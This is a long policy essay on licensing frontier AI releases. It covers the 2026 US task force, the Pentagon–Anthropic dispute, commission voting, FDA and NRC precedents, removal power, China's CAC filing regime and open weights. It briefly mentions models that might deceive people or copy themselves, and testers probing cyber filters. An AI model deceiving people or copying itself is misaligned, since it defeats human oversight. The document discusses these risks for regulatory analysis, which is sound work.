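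President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, heads it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair. The other members are Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. MeriTalk also calls Kupor a vice chair. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and the announcement listed no powers for it.

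It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to review AI's risks and the existing law. In December it agreed dates with the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board should aim to meet to review compliance, according to CNA. These dates are not legally binding. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits.

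In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton described his approach by comparing AI with aviation, saying, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." The FAA did have both duties by law in its early decades, but Congress removed promotion from its primary duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The SEC, Clayton's other example, still considers capital raising alongside investor protection. A double mandate can therefore last, but it is more dangerous where a mistake can kill people who never bought the product.

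Other members lean the same way. Michael warned in November that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a rule that would kill the industry (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because adversaries would not slow down, though he wants officials to check companies' safety claims for themselves (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

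Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection and civil rights. Ferguson's membership partly answers this concern, since his agency enforces consumer law. But if the Force comes to decide which models may be released, an intelligence chief will lead the decision and one of his deputies will represent a very large customer.

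### When the licensor is also a customer

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he formally did so. The Pentagon then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

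The government had used two statutes, and courts disagreed about the resulting designations. In August a federal court in California held that one was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the question was what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it performing tasks the military needed.

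Any buyer may turn down a product whose maker limits its use, and an army has better reasons than most. Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, but the designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they objected in their brief that Hegseth had announced his decision before giving reasons for it. They added that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

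A release licence would sharpen this conflict. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, trains its model to refuse requests for working cyberattacks. That refusal is evidence of safety in a licence application, but a military buyer would see it as a defect. If the same officials handle both licensing and military purchasing, they can ask for a version without the refusal and delay the application until they get it, and outsiders could not tell that delay from a careful review. There can also be pressure to approve a model, since a ministry that already depends on it will not want the licensing office to find it dangerous.

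No published evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute caused the June hold. But the two overlapped, and some officials thought the dispute had already led to Burns's removal as director of the testing centre. An applicant in Anthropic's position would have trouble believing that only the test results counted.

### What safeguards could have changed

Separating the licensing office from the agencies that promote or buy the product would have changed the AEC most. Congress eventually did this, and if it had done so in 1954, the licensing staff might have controlled their own research money during the dispute over cooling. Separation would also have exempted the AI testing centre from Commerce's new integrity policy, though whether its director could then have resisted a request to resign depends on the law on dismissal. It would have changed little about the chip terms, because the president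 negotiated them himself and any office under him would have carried them out.

A duty to publish reasons would have helped in all three cases. Congress would have seen the 1965 accident figures and known what risk it was asking the public to bear. Commerce would have had to explain at the time, instead of months later, why a company on the Pentagon's military list should get 150,000 chips. The testing centre could not have stopped speaking publicly just because an official told it to.

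A legal duty to publish needs somebody to enforce it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law put its annual reports online, but in 2026 it moved them behind a login for holders of a Defense Department card. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) gives the official explanation that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That worry may be sincere, but the office had also lost about 74% of its staff.

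A classified annex would address that worry better than publishing nothing. The authority would publish its decision and main reasons, and put the dangerous details in an annex that cleared members of Congress and judges could read. This suits the testing centre best, since it could publish that a model had failed a hacking test without revealing how. For chips, an annex could hold the intelligence about a buyer's military ties. An annex would not have helped at the AEC in 1965, and might have done harm, because the accident figures contained no military secrets and officials could have used it to hide embarrassing numbers.

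An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside a department and reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The AEC's laboratory scientists had no inspector general to turn to when they doubted the cooling rules, because the law that set up the position at 12 departments and agencies was not passed until 1978. Commerce's inspector general could establish whether licensing staff objected to the Tencent approval and who overruled them, or whether anyone has altered a finding about an AI model. However, the inspector general cannot reverse a decision, and the job is not secure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

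None of these measures would have stopped the H200 sales if the president still wanted them after reading everyone's reasons; only a statute could have. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the proposals lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would also prevent the licensing office from approving a sale that turned out to be harmless.

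## Commissions, advisory committees and recorded dissent

Congress could put a commission, rather than one person, in charge of a single licensing authority. In September 2026 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed this structure in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. His agency would have a chair and about five members, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead of a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency. He thinks several members would deliberate more and bring more points of view to the agency's leadership. He also favors making the commission independent of the president to reduce political pressure, though he acknowledges arguments against this.

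The commission would investigate AI companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The statute might also tell it to weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules, which would help to limit false refusals. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it. (Senator Warner's AI Safety Board would also have several members.)

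### What a majority vote does

The lone regulator in the earlier example misjudges a release about one time in six. Suppose five commissioners decide by majority vote, each is equally likely to err, and their errors are independent. The commission is wrong only if at least three members are wrong. The probability that three particular members are wrong and the other two right is (1/6)<sup>3</sup> × (5/6)<sup>2</sup>, and there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the cases in which four or five are wrong gives a probability of error of 276/7,776, or 3.5%. It would be 7.4% with three members and 1.8% with seven.

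A commission that decides by simple majority makes fewer false approvals and fewer false refusals, whereas adding a second office with a veto reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. If the statute requires more than a simple majority, the commission becomes more like a series of offices that each hold a veto.

| Votes needed to approve, out of five | Harmful release approved | Good release refused |
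|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 59.8% |

These figures assume that the members' errors are independent, but commissioners who read the same staff report will often make the same mistake. Suppose one report in ten misleads all five members, their other errors are independent, and each member is still wrong one time in six overall. The majority would be wrong 10.3% of the time. Adding members would hardly lower that rate, because the misleading reports account for 10 of the 10.3 percentage points.

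A shared mandate can have the same effect as a shared report. The Atomic Energy Commission also had five members, but all five were responsible for promoting nuclear power, and the commission kept its accident estimates from Congress.

Deference also reduces the gain. Members of the FDA's outside committees used to vote in turn, knowing how earlier members had voted, until the agency switched to simultaneous votes in 2007. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often members followed one another. It estimated that around half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members did this in about 9% of the votes cast in turn. About 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote under the old procedure, compared with 26% under the new one.

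Copying the chair can make a committee much less accurate even when it changes few votes. Suppose the chair of a five-member committee speaks first, and each of the other members copies the chair half the time and otherwise votes independently. Copying changes only 14% of their votes, but the committee's error rate rises from 3.5% to 13.5%, because every copied vote is wrong when the chair is wrong.

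### Groups and individuals in experiments

While he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the economist Alan Blinder came to doubt models that treat a central bank as one person. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether groups make better decisions than individuals, and whether they make them more slowly.

One hundred students, in groups of five, watched a computer draw balls from an urn that began half blue and half red. Before one of the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to guess which colour. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each extra draw after the change. Each student played alone and with their group. Individuals guessed wrong 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%. Leaving out the early rounds, when the students were still learning the game, narrows the gap from 5 percentage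 points to 2.9.

In a second game, students set interest rates in a simulated economy and had to work out whether a hidden shock required a rise or a cut. Individuals first moved the rate in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, and groups 9.5% of the time.

Five independent voters who were each wrong 15.7% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 3% of the time. The groups therefore got between two-fifths and half of the improvement that independence would have given them. One likely reason for the shortfall is that all five members saw the same evidence, so an unlucky run of balls misled everyone. Commissioners who relied on a single set of test results would have the same problem. A commission could reduce it by giving some members a second team's results to read first.

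Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees versus individuals*, repeated the interest-rate experiment at the London School of Economics. They attributed some of the groups' advantage to majority voting, and a significant further part to members sharing information and seeing how the others voted. But seeing each other's votes also let members of FDA committees copy one another. A commission could keep most of the benefits of majority voting and discussion if each member wrote down a judgement before the meeting, then discussed the case, then voted.

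Groups also needed no more evidence than individuals. In the urn game, groups waited 6.6 draws after the change and individuals waited 6.4, a difference that could easily be chance. However, Blinder and Morgan counted draws rather than minutes, and they were quite certain that groups took longer by the clock. An authority with a 90-day deadline would have to allow for the extra time.

Requiring unanimity made almost no difference to accuracy. Once three or four of the five students agreed, the others went along with them, whichever rule applied. But the students had the same goal and shared the same payment, and commissioners from rival parties might hold out much longer.

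In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the interest-rate game with 252 Berkeley students. Groups again did better than individuals, averaging 86.6 points out of 100 against 81.1. Groups of eight barely outscored groups of four, which suggests that Congress would gain little by adding seats to Sunstein's five. Some groups had a designated leader, the student with the best individual score, who broke ties and earned double, but these groups did no better than those without one. A chair may still help run an agency, but the experiment gives no reason to let the chair dominate its decisions.

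### Aducanumab and the FDA's outside committees

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. Its best-known disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, a Biogen drug that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of a drug because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. Further data showed slower decline among high-dose patients in one trial, but no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. An FDA statistician's review, which the committee could read, had also found the evidence inadequate.

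The agency approved the drug in June 2021 on a different ground, through a procedure called accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid, and it had not asked the committee to vote on whether that effect was enough. Three committee members resigned within days. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, later limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling it.

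Aducanumab's commercial failure does not prove that the committee was right. The committee and the FDA had also answered different questions. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's method, the FDA should approve an Alzheimer's drug that has more than a 28% chance of working (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18)). Evidence that gives a drug only that chance is not strong, so a person could agree with the committee that the evidence was not strong and still agree with the FDA's decision to approve the drug. But the method uses an average figure for the harm of treatment, which may be too low for aducanumab because many patients on the high dose developed brain swelling or small bleeds.

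The FDA's clearest mistake was to change the question after the vote without consulting the committee again. In 2023 it asked a committee about a similar drug, lecanemab, and gave it full approval after all six members voted that a large trial had confirmed a benefit.

The FDA follows its advisory committees most of the time. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings held from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. But Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that for prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, the agency more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote. The earlier study also covered medical devices,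 which may explain part of the difference.

A high rate of agreement does not show that committees change many decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the experts may persuade the FDA, predict what it was already going to do, or sit on a committee it arranged to get the answer it wanted. The number of meetings also fell by more than half over the period, and the FDA rarely called a committee back before approving a drug the committee had rejected. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, suggests that the FDA chooses strategically when to ask for outside advice.

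An AI authority with the same freedom could skip votes that might be awkward. A statute could instead require a committee vote on every model above a certain capability level, and a second vote if the authority's reasons for approval changed.

### Votes and dissent at the NRC

The NRC makes more of its internal disagreement public. Its commissioners vote in writing on most policy questions, and the agency publishes the votes with each member's comments. In February 2012 they voted 4–1 to license the two new reactors at Vogtle. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licence did not require the owner to make the safety changes the NRC was preparing after the Fukushima accident. The other four thought the agency could require those changes separately.

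Jaczko's dissent did not change the licence. A month later the NRC ordered reactor owners, including Vogtle's, to prepare for a long loss of power like the one at Fukushima. That order supports the majority's view that the licence could go ahead. Because both sides had published their reasons, outsiders could compare the majority's prediction with what the agency then did.

NRC employees who think the agency has made a safety mistake can also file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues examines it, a senior manager decides and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one asking for the plant to close until its owner had shown that its equipment would survive an earthquake. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The agency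 rejected his argument in 2014, and again on appeal, because it had already assessed the plant for strong shaking from another fault.

The procedure forced the agency to answer a specific technical claim from someone who knew the plant, but Peck lost, so his case does not prove that the procedure corrects mistakes. Boeing's authorized representatives had no comparable procedure when they questioned MCAS.

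An AI authority could give its testers the same right. Suppose the authority wants to approve the cyber filters of Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, and one tester thinks a patient attacker would still get through. She files an objection, and two colleagues from another team have ten days to repeat her attack. The authority then publishes both views, with the method of attack in a classified annex. If criminals later use that method, everyone can see that the authority was warned. The procedure would add ten days, and managers could still punish her in less visible ways, such as giving her dull work.

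### The president's power to dismiss commissioners

By law, the president could dismiss a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025 without giving any such reason. A year later the Supreme Court made such protections against dismissal very hard to defend.

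On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that the Constitution does not let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Their dismissal ended an even split between the parties. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection and that Congress had relied on for many other independent agencies.

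The ruling defines executive power broadly. Under the ruling, an agency uses executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, and the president must be free to dismiss anyone who uses that power. The FTC used it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court. A commission that granted and refused release licences would almost certainly be in the same position.

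Chief Justice Roberts also argued on practical grounds that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge, whereas an agency insulated from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress. Members of a commission can blame each other for a false approval. But voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they can understand, and the administration kept its criteria for reviewing AI models secret.

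The Court left a few exceptions open, and two of them bear on AI:

- The Federal Reserve keeps its protection. In a second case that day, by five votes to four, the Court stopped Trump from dismissing one of its governors, as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026) reports. The reasoning depends on a tradition of central banking that goes back to the country's founding, and an AI regulator has no such history.
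- A body that only investigates and informs may not use executive power at all. An independent AI board could therefore perhaps test models and publish its findings, as long as somebody else decided on the licence.

Removal protections also remain an open question for specialist courts such as the Tax Court and for "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint and supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that older cases let Congress protect some of these officers, but that the new ruling casts doubt on those protections. The head of testing at an AI commission might therefore have more protection from removal than the commissioners, or none.

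Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make his commission independent. As a substitute, a president could promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

Congress can still control how a commission acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can require Senate approval of members, set procedures the commission must follow, set a minimum number of members who must be present, and require more than a simple majority for decisions. On a five-member commission, the president's party usually holds three seats, so requiring four votes would force its members to persuade at least one member from outside the party.

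Requiring four of five votes protects the public only if models cannot be released without approval. The president could get round the rule by dismissing both opponents, since the remaining three members could never reach four votes. If release requires approval, the dismissals would halt every release, which gives him a good reason to fill the seats. But if models may be released unless four members object, the commission could no longer block any of them.

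### How much weight advice should have

The authority could be free to ignore an outside committee's advice, required to respond to it, or bound to follow it. The FDA may ignore its committees. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot change an aviation rule, but federal law requires the transport secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any.

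Suppose the authority is wrong one time in six, a committee of five is wrong 3.5% of the time, and the two make independent errors.

| Status of the committee's advice | Harmful release approved | Good release refused |
|---|---|---|
| The authority ignores it | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| The authority must answer it, and gives way in half of all disagreements | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| A negative vote binds the authority, but a positive vote does not | 0.6% | 19.6% |
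| Every vote binds the authority | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Binding advice looks best here only because the example makes the committee much more accurate. A committee that meets for one day may know less than officials who have tested a model for two months, especially if the committee cannot see classified evidence. A committee whose votes were binding would also be using executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members.

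Requiring the authority to answer the committee avoids most of these problems. The authority still makes the decision, so the committee can stay independent, and officials who know something the committee does not can explain their reasons, in a classified annex if necessary. The requirement works only if the answer must address the committee's actual objection. The FDA, for example, would have had to explain why removing amyloid was enough to justify approving aducanumab after ten experts had rejected the main trial.

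### Delay, deadlock and party loyalty

Suppose a commission's extra deliberation reduces the value of each good release by a twentieth, the figure used earlier for a review. A lone regulator, without this delay, loses 16.7% of the value of good releases through mistaken refusals. A commission of five independent members loses 8.4%, including the loss from delay. If misleading staff reports raise the commission's error rate to 10.3%, it loses 14.8%, which removes most of its advantage on good releases. It would still make fewer false approvals than the lone regulator.

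Vacancies can cause deadlock. If one of the five seats is empty, the four remaining independent members split evenly 12% of the time, and the default outcome then applies. Too many vacancies can also leave a commission unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum when Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year.

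Party seats help only if the members who hold them judge independently. If the three members from the president's party settle their position by majority vote and then vote together, the other two never affect the result, and the commission's error rate rises from 3.5% to 7.4%. If all three follow the White House, the error rate returns to one in six. After *Slaughter*, members have more reason to follow the White House, because the president can dismiss any of them for a vote he dislikes.

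The need for speed in an emergency is easier to handle. A statute could let the chair stop a model for ten days on the chair's own authority and require a vote of the full commission to extend the hold. The hold on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days on one secretary's authority. Under such a rule, he would have had to persuade two colleagues by the tenth day to keep it in place.

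## China's approval of public AI services and the limits of a US licence

Since August 2023 China has required something close to a release licence for public chatbots. A company must assess the safety of its service and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had completed 1,245 of these filings, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

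China's filing system for public AI services works much more like approval than registration, because officials can question a service and send it back before they complete the filing. Formally it is a filing rather than a licence, and the Chinese word for it usually means putting something on record.

### From assessment to filing number

The rules are in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English translation of the 2023 text. The duty to assess and file applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes almost any general chatbot. Research and tools that a company uses only internally are exempt.

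The developer does most of the testing or hires an assessor to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, covers the training data, the model's answers and the safety measures around the service. (A national standard with much the same contents replaced it in November 2025.) The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, which is a sensible protection against models that refuse everything awkward.

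The developer sends its results to the local office of the CAC, and the national office completes the filing. The measures set no deadline for this review. In 2024 someone at an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is one company's account, but an applicant that has to guess the standard is in much the same position as Anthropic was in June 2026.

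After filing, the company must display the model's name and filing number. Users can complain and officials can inspect the service. If the model produces banned content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model only has to register it with the local office. By the end of October, companies had registered 955 such applications.

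### Volume and speed

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025. The later figures come from the regulator's notices, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) also report.

| Period | Services filed | Total by the end | Applications registered |
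|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 |

A US authority that licensed 20 frontier models a year would handle as many cases in that year as the CAC now completes in about nine days, so the number of applications is no reason to think a licence unworkable. However, the CAC maintains this pace by leaving most of the work to applicants, as the FAA did with Boeing.

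The totals do not show how long applicants waited. If the CAC completed 66 services a month, a new applicant would wait about three months behind a queue of 200 and about six months behind a queue of 400, but the table would be the same in both cases. The notices also leave out refusals and companies that gave up. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Some of that delay may have been ordinary product development.

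Chinese companies have still built some of the world's strongest models under this system. That fits the earlier point that a release licence does little to slow a technical race.

### Rules that changed with the products

The regulator loosened its draft rules within months. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, from April 2023, would have required a security assessment before any service was offered to the public. It would also have required accurate output and given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version, published that July, narrowed the assessment requirement, required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and dropped the three-month limit.

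Regulators have since added rules for particular products. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces them from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to services that imitate human companions in 2026. The latest filings include one such companion service and three assistants that run on the phone itself. The regulator announced the three assistants, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, in September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

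Congress could also issue temporary rules and correct them later. This would be harder than in China because companies can challenge each change in court, and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require both houses to approve a new definition of the systems covered.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

The system screens mainly for prohibited content. The measures ban content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system or harms national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity, discrimination and false information. The committee's list of 31 risks begins with breaches of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights.

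An official can judge most of these answers by reading them, but finding out whether a model gives a novice material help with a pathogen takes something closer to the randomised trial described earlier. In its document, the committee tells developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

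The pass marks would also be far too lenient. One unacceptable answer in ten may be merely embarrassing for a chatbot's maker, but that rate would be unacceptable for instructions on spreading a disease. Even if all 1,000 sampled answers were acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million hostile requests might produce 3,000 harmful answers. The number could be higher still, because hostile users choose questions they think will get harmful answers.

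China's experience gives little evidence of how often a regulator would misjudge a catastrophic risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not publish the models it rejects, so outsiders can't estimate how often it wrongly rejects one. The absence of an AI disaster since 2023 is weak evidence that its approvals were sound, because such disasters would be rare anyway.

### Published weights

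DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models. The interim measures apply to services that use generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China. They cover DeepSeek's own chatbot and also a public chatbot that another Chinese company builds on DeepSeek's weights. Publishing the weights is not obviously a service of this kind, and the measures do not mention it.

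As written, the measures do not require DeepSeek to get approval before publishing weights, though officials could interpret "service" more broadly or contact the company informally. But the system does not cover a foreigner who downloads the weights and runs them abroad, so Americans cannot count on the CAC having checked what they download.

An American licence would bind developers under US law and companies selling services in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. As the earlier calculation for five countries showed, one regulator that is lenient or does not review weights at all can be enough for a model's weights to be released.

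### The time a refusal buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Suppose the American authority bars Larkspur's model, and foreign developers' open-weight models stay that far behind. Anyone could then download an equally capable model about four months after Larkspur's would have gone on sale without a review. If the review took 90 days, the refusal would delay public access to that capability by only about one more month.

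The real figure could be higher, because developers often train new models on the answers of released ones, which they couldn't do with a refused model. It could be lower if a foreign company already had a similar unpublished model. The gap also varies between skills, so for a refusal over hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks is a better guide than a general average.

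A four-month delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose a dangerous capability would do harm at a steady rate for two years, until defences caught up. Delaying its release by four months would avoid a sixth of that harm. If defenders also repaired half the weaknesses in that time, harm would occur at half the rate for the remaining 20 months, and the total avoided would rise to 58%. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the repairs, so an authority that refuses a public release should usually let hospitals, banks and security teams use the model in the meantime.

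A refusal can also backfire. Larkspur can cut off a customer who abuses its filtered model, but people who download a foreign substitute can remove its filters and can't be cut off. Once an equally capable open model is available, blocking Larkspur's model mostly hurts people who would have used it properly. A ban on publishing the weights of a leading American model is easier to defend, since publication would eliminate the four-month gap.

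In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead in AI the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using. That is a good argument for getting American models to defenders quickly, but not for releasing them to everyone else on the same day.

### Chips, cloud computing and hosting

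The United States could try to lengthen the gap by limiting the computing power available to foreign developers. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers.

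If such controls doubled the gap to eight months, a refusal in the example would avoid a third of the harm even without any repairs. But the controls seem to have had a limited effect on models so far. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, yet Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, which are only months behind. Controls have no effect on weights that are already public, and they work slowly because companies keep the chips they already have.

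Congress could instead regulate who may host or use foreign weights, as China already does. Its standards committee requires a public service built on another company's model to use one that has been filed, and the measures let the authorities act against foreign services that break the rules. An American version could bar cloud companies and download sites from offering unlicensed models above a certain capability.

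Large models are hard to run at home, which would help with enforcing a hosting rule. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and an H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than seven chips. The rule would stop many casual users, but a criminal group could buy a suitable server or rent one abroad, and foreign attackers would be unaffected. Law-abiding American security teams would be unable to study the model that attackers were using against them.

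### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The remaining option is for the two governments to restrict the same releases. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

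The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would report harm that had already begun, and most of what it needs to operate is not yet in place. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side, and probably assign technical staff. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

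Pre-release testing is at least on the agenda. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this. The next session was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Before that session, the two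 governments had not published a common test, a shared threshold or a promise to respect each other's refusals.

A broad treaty looks unlikely. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms-control agreement for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The chip controls also make agreement harder, since China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November rule.

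A narrow agreement might have a better chance. Each government could ban its developers from publishing the weights of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, since an epidemic would threaten both countries. China would have to extend its rules on services to cover weights, and the two regulators would have to agree on a test, which would be difficult because one specialises in political content and the other in cyberattacks. A breach would be easy to detect, because anyone could download the model and test it, but by then neither government could withdraw it.
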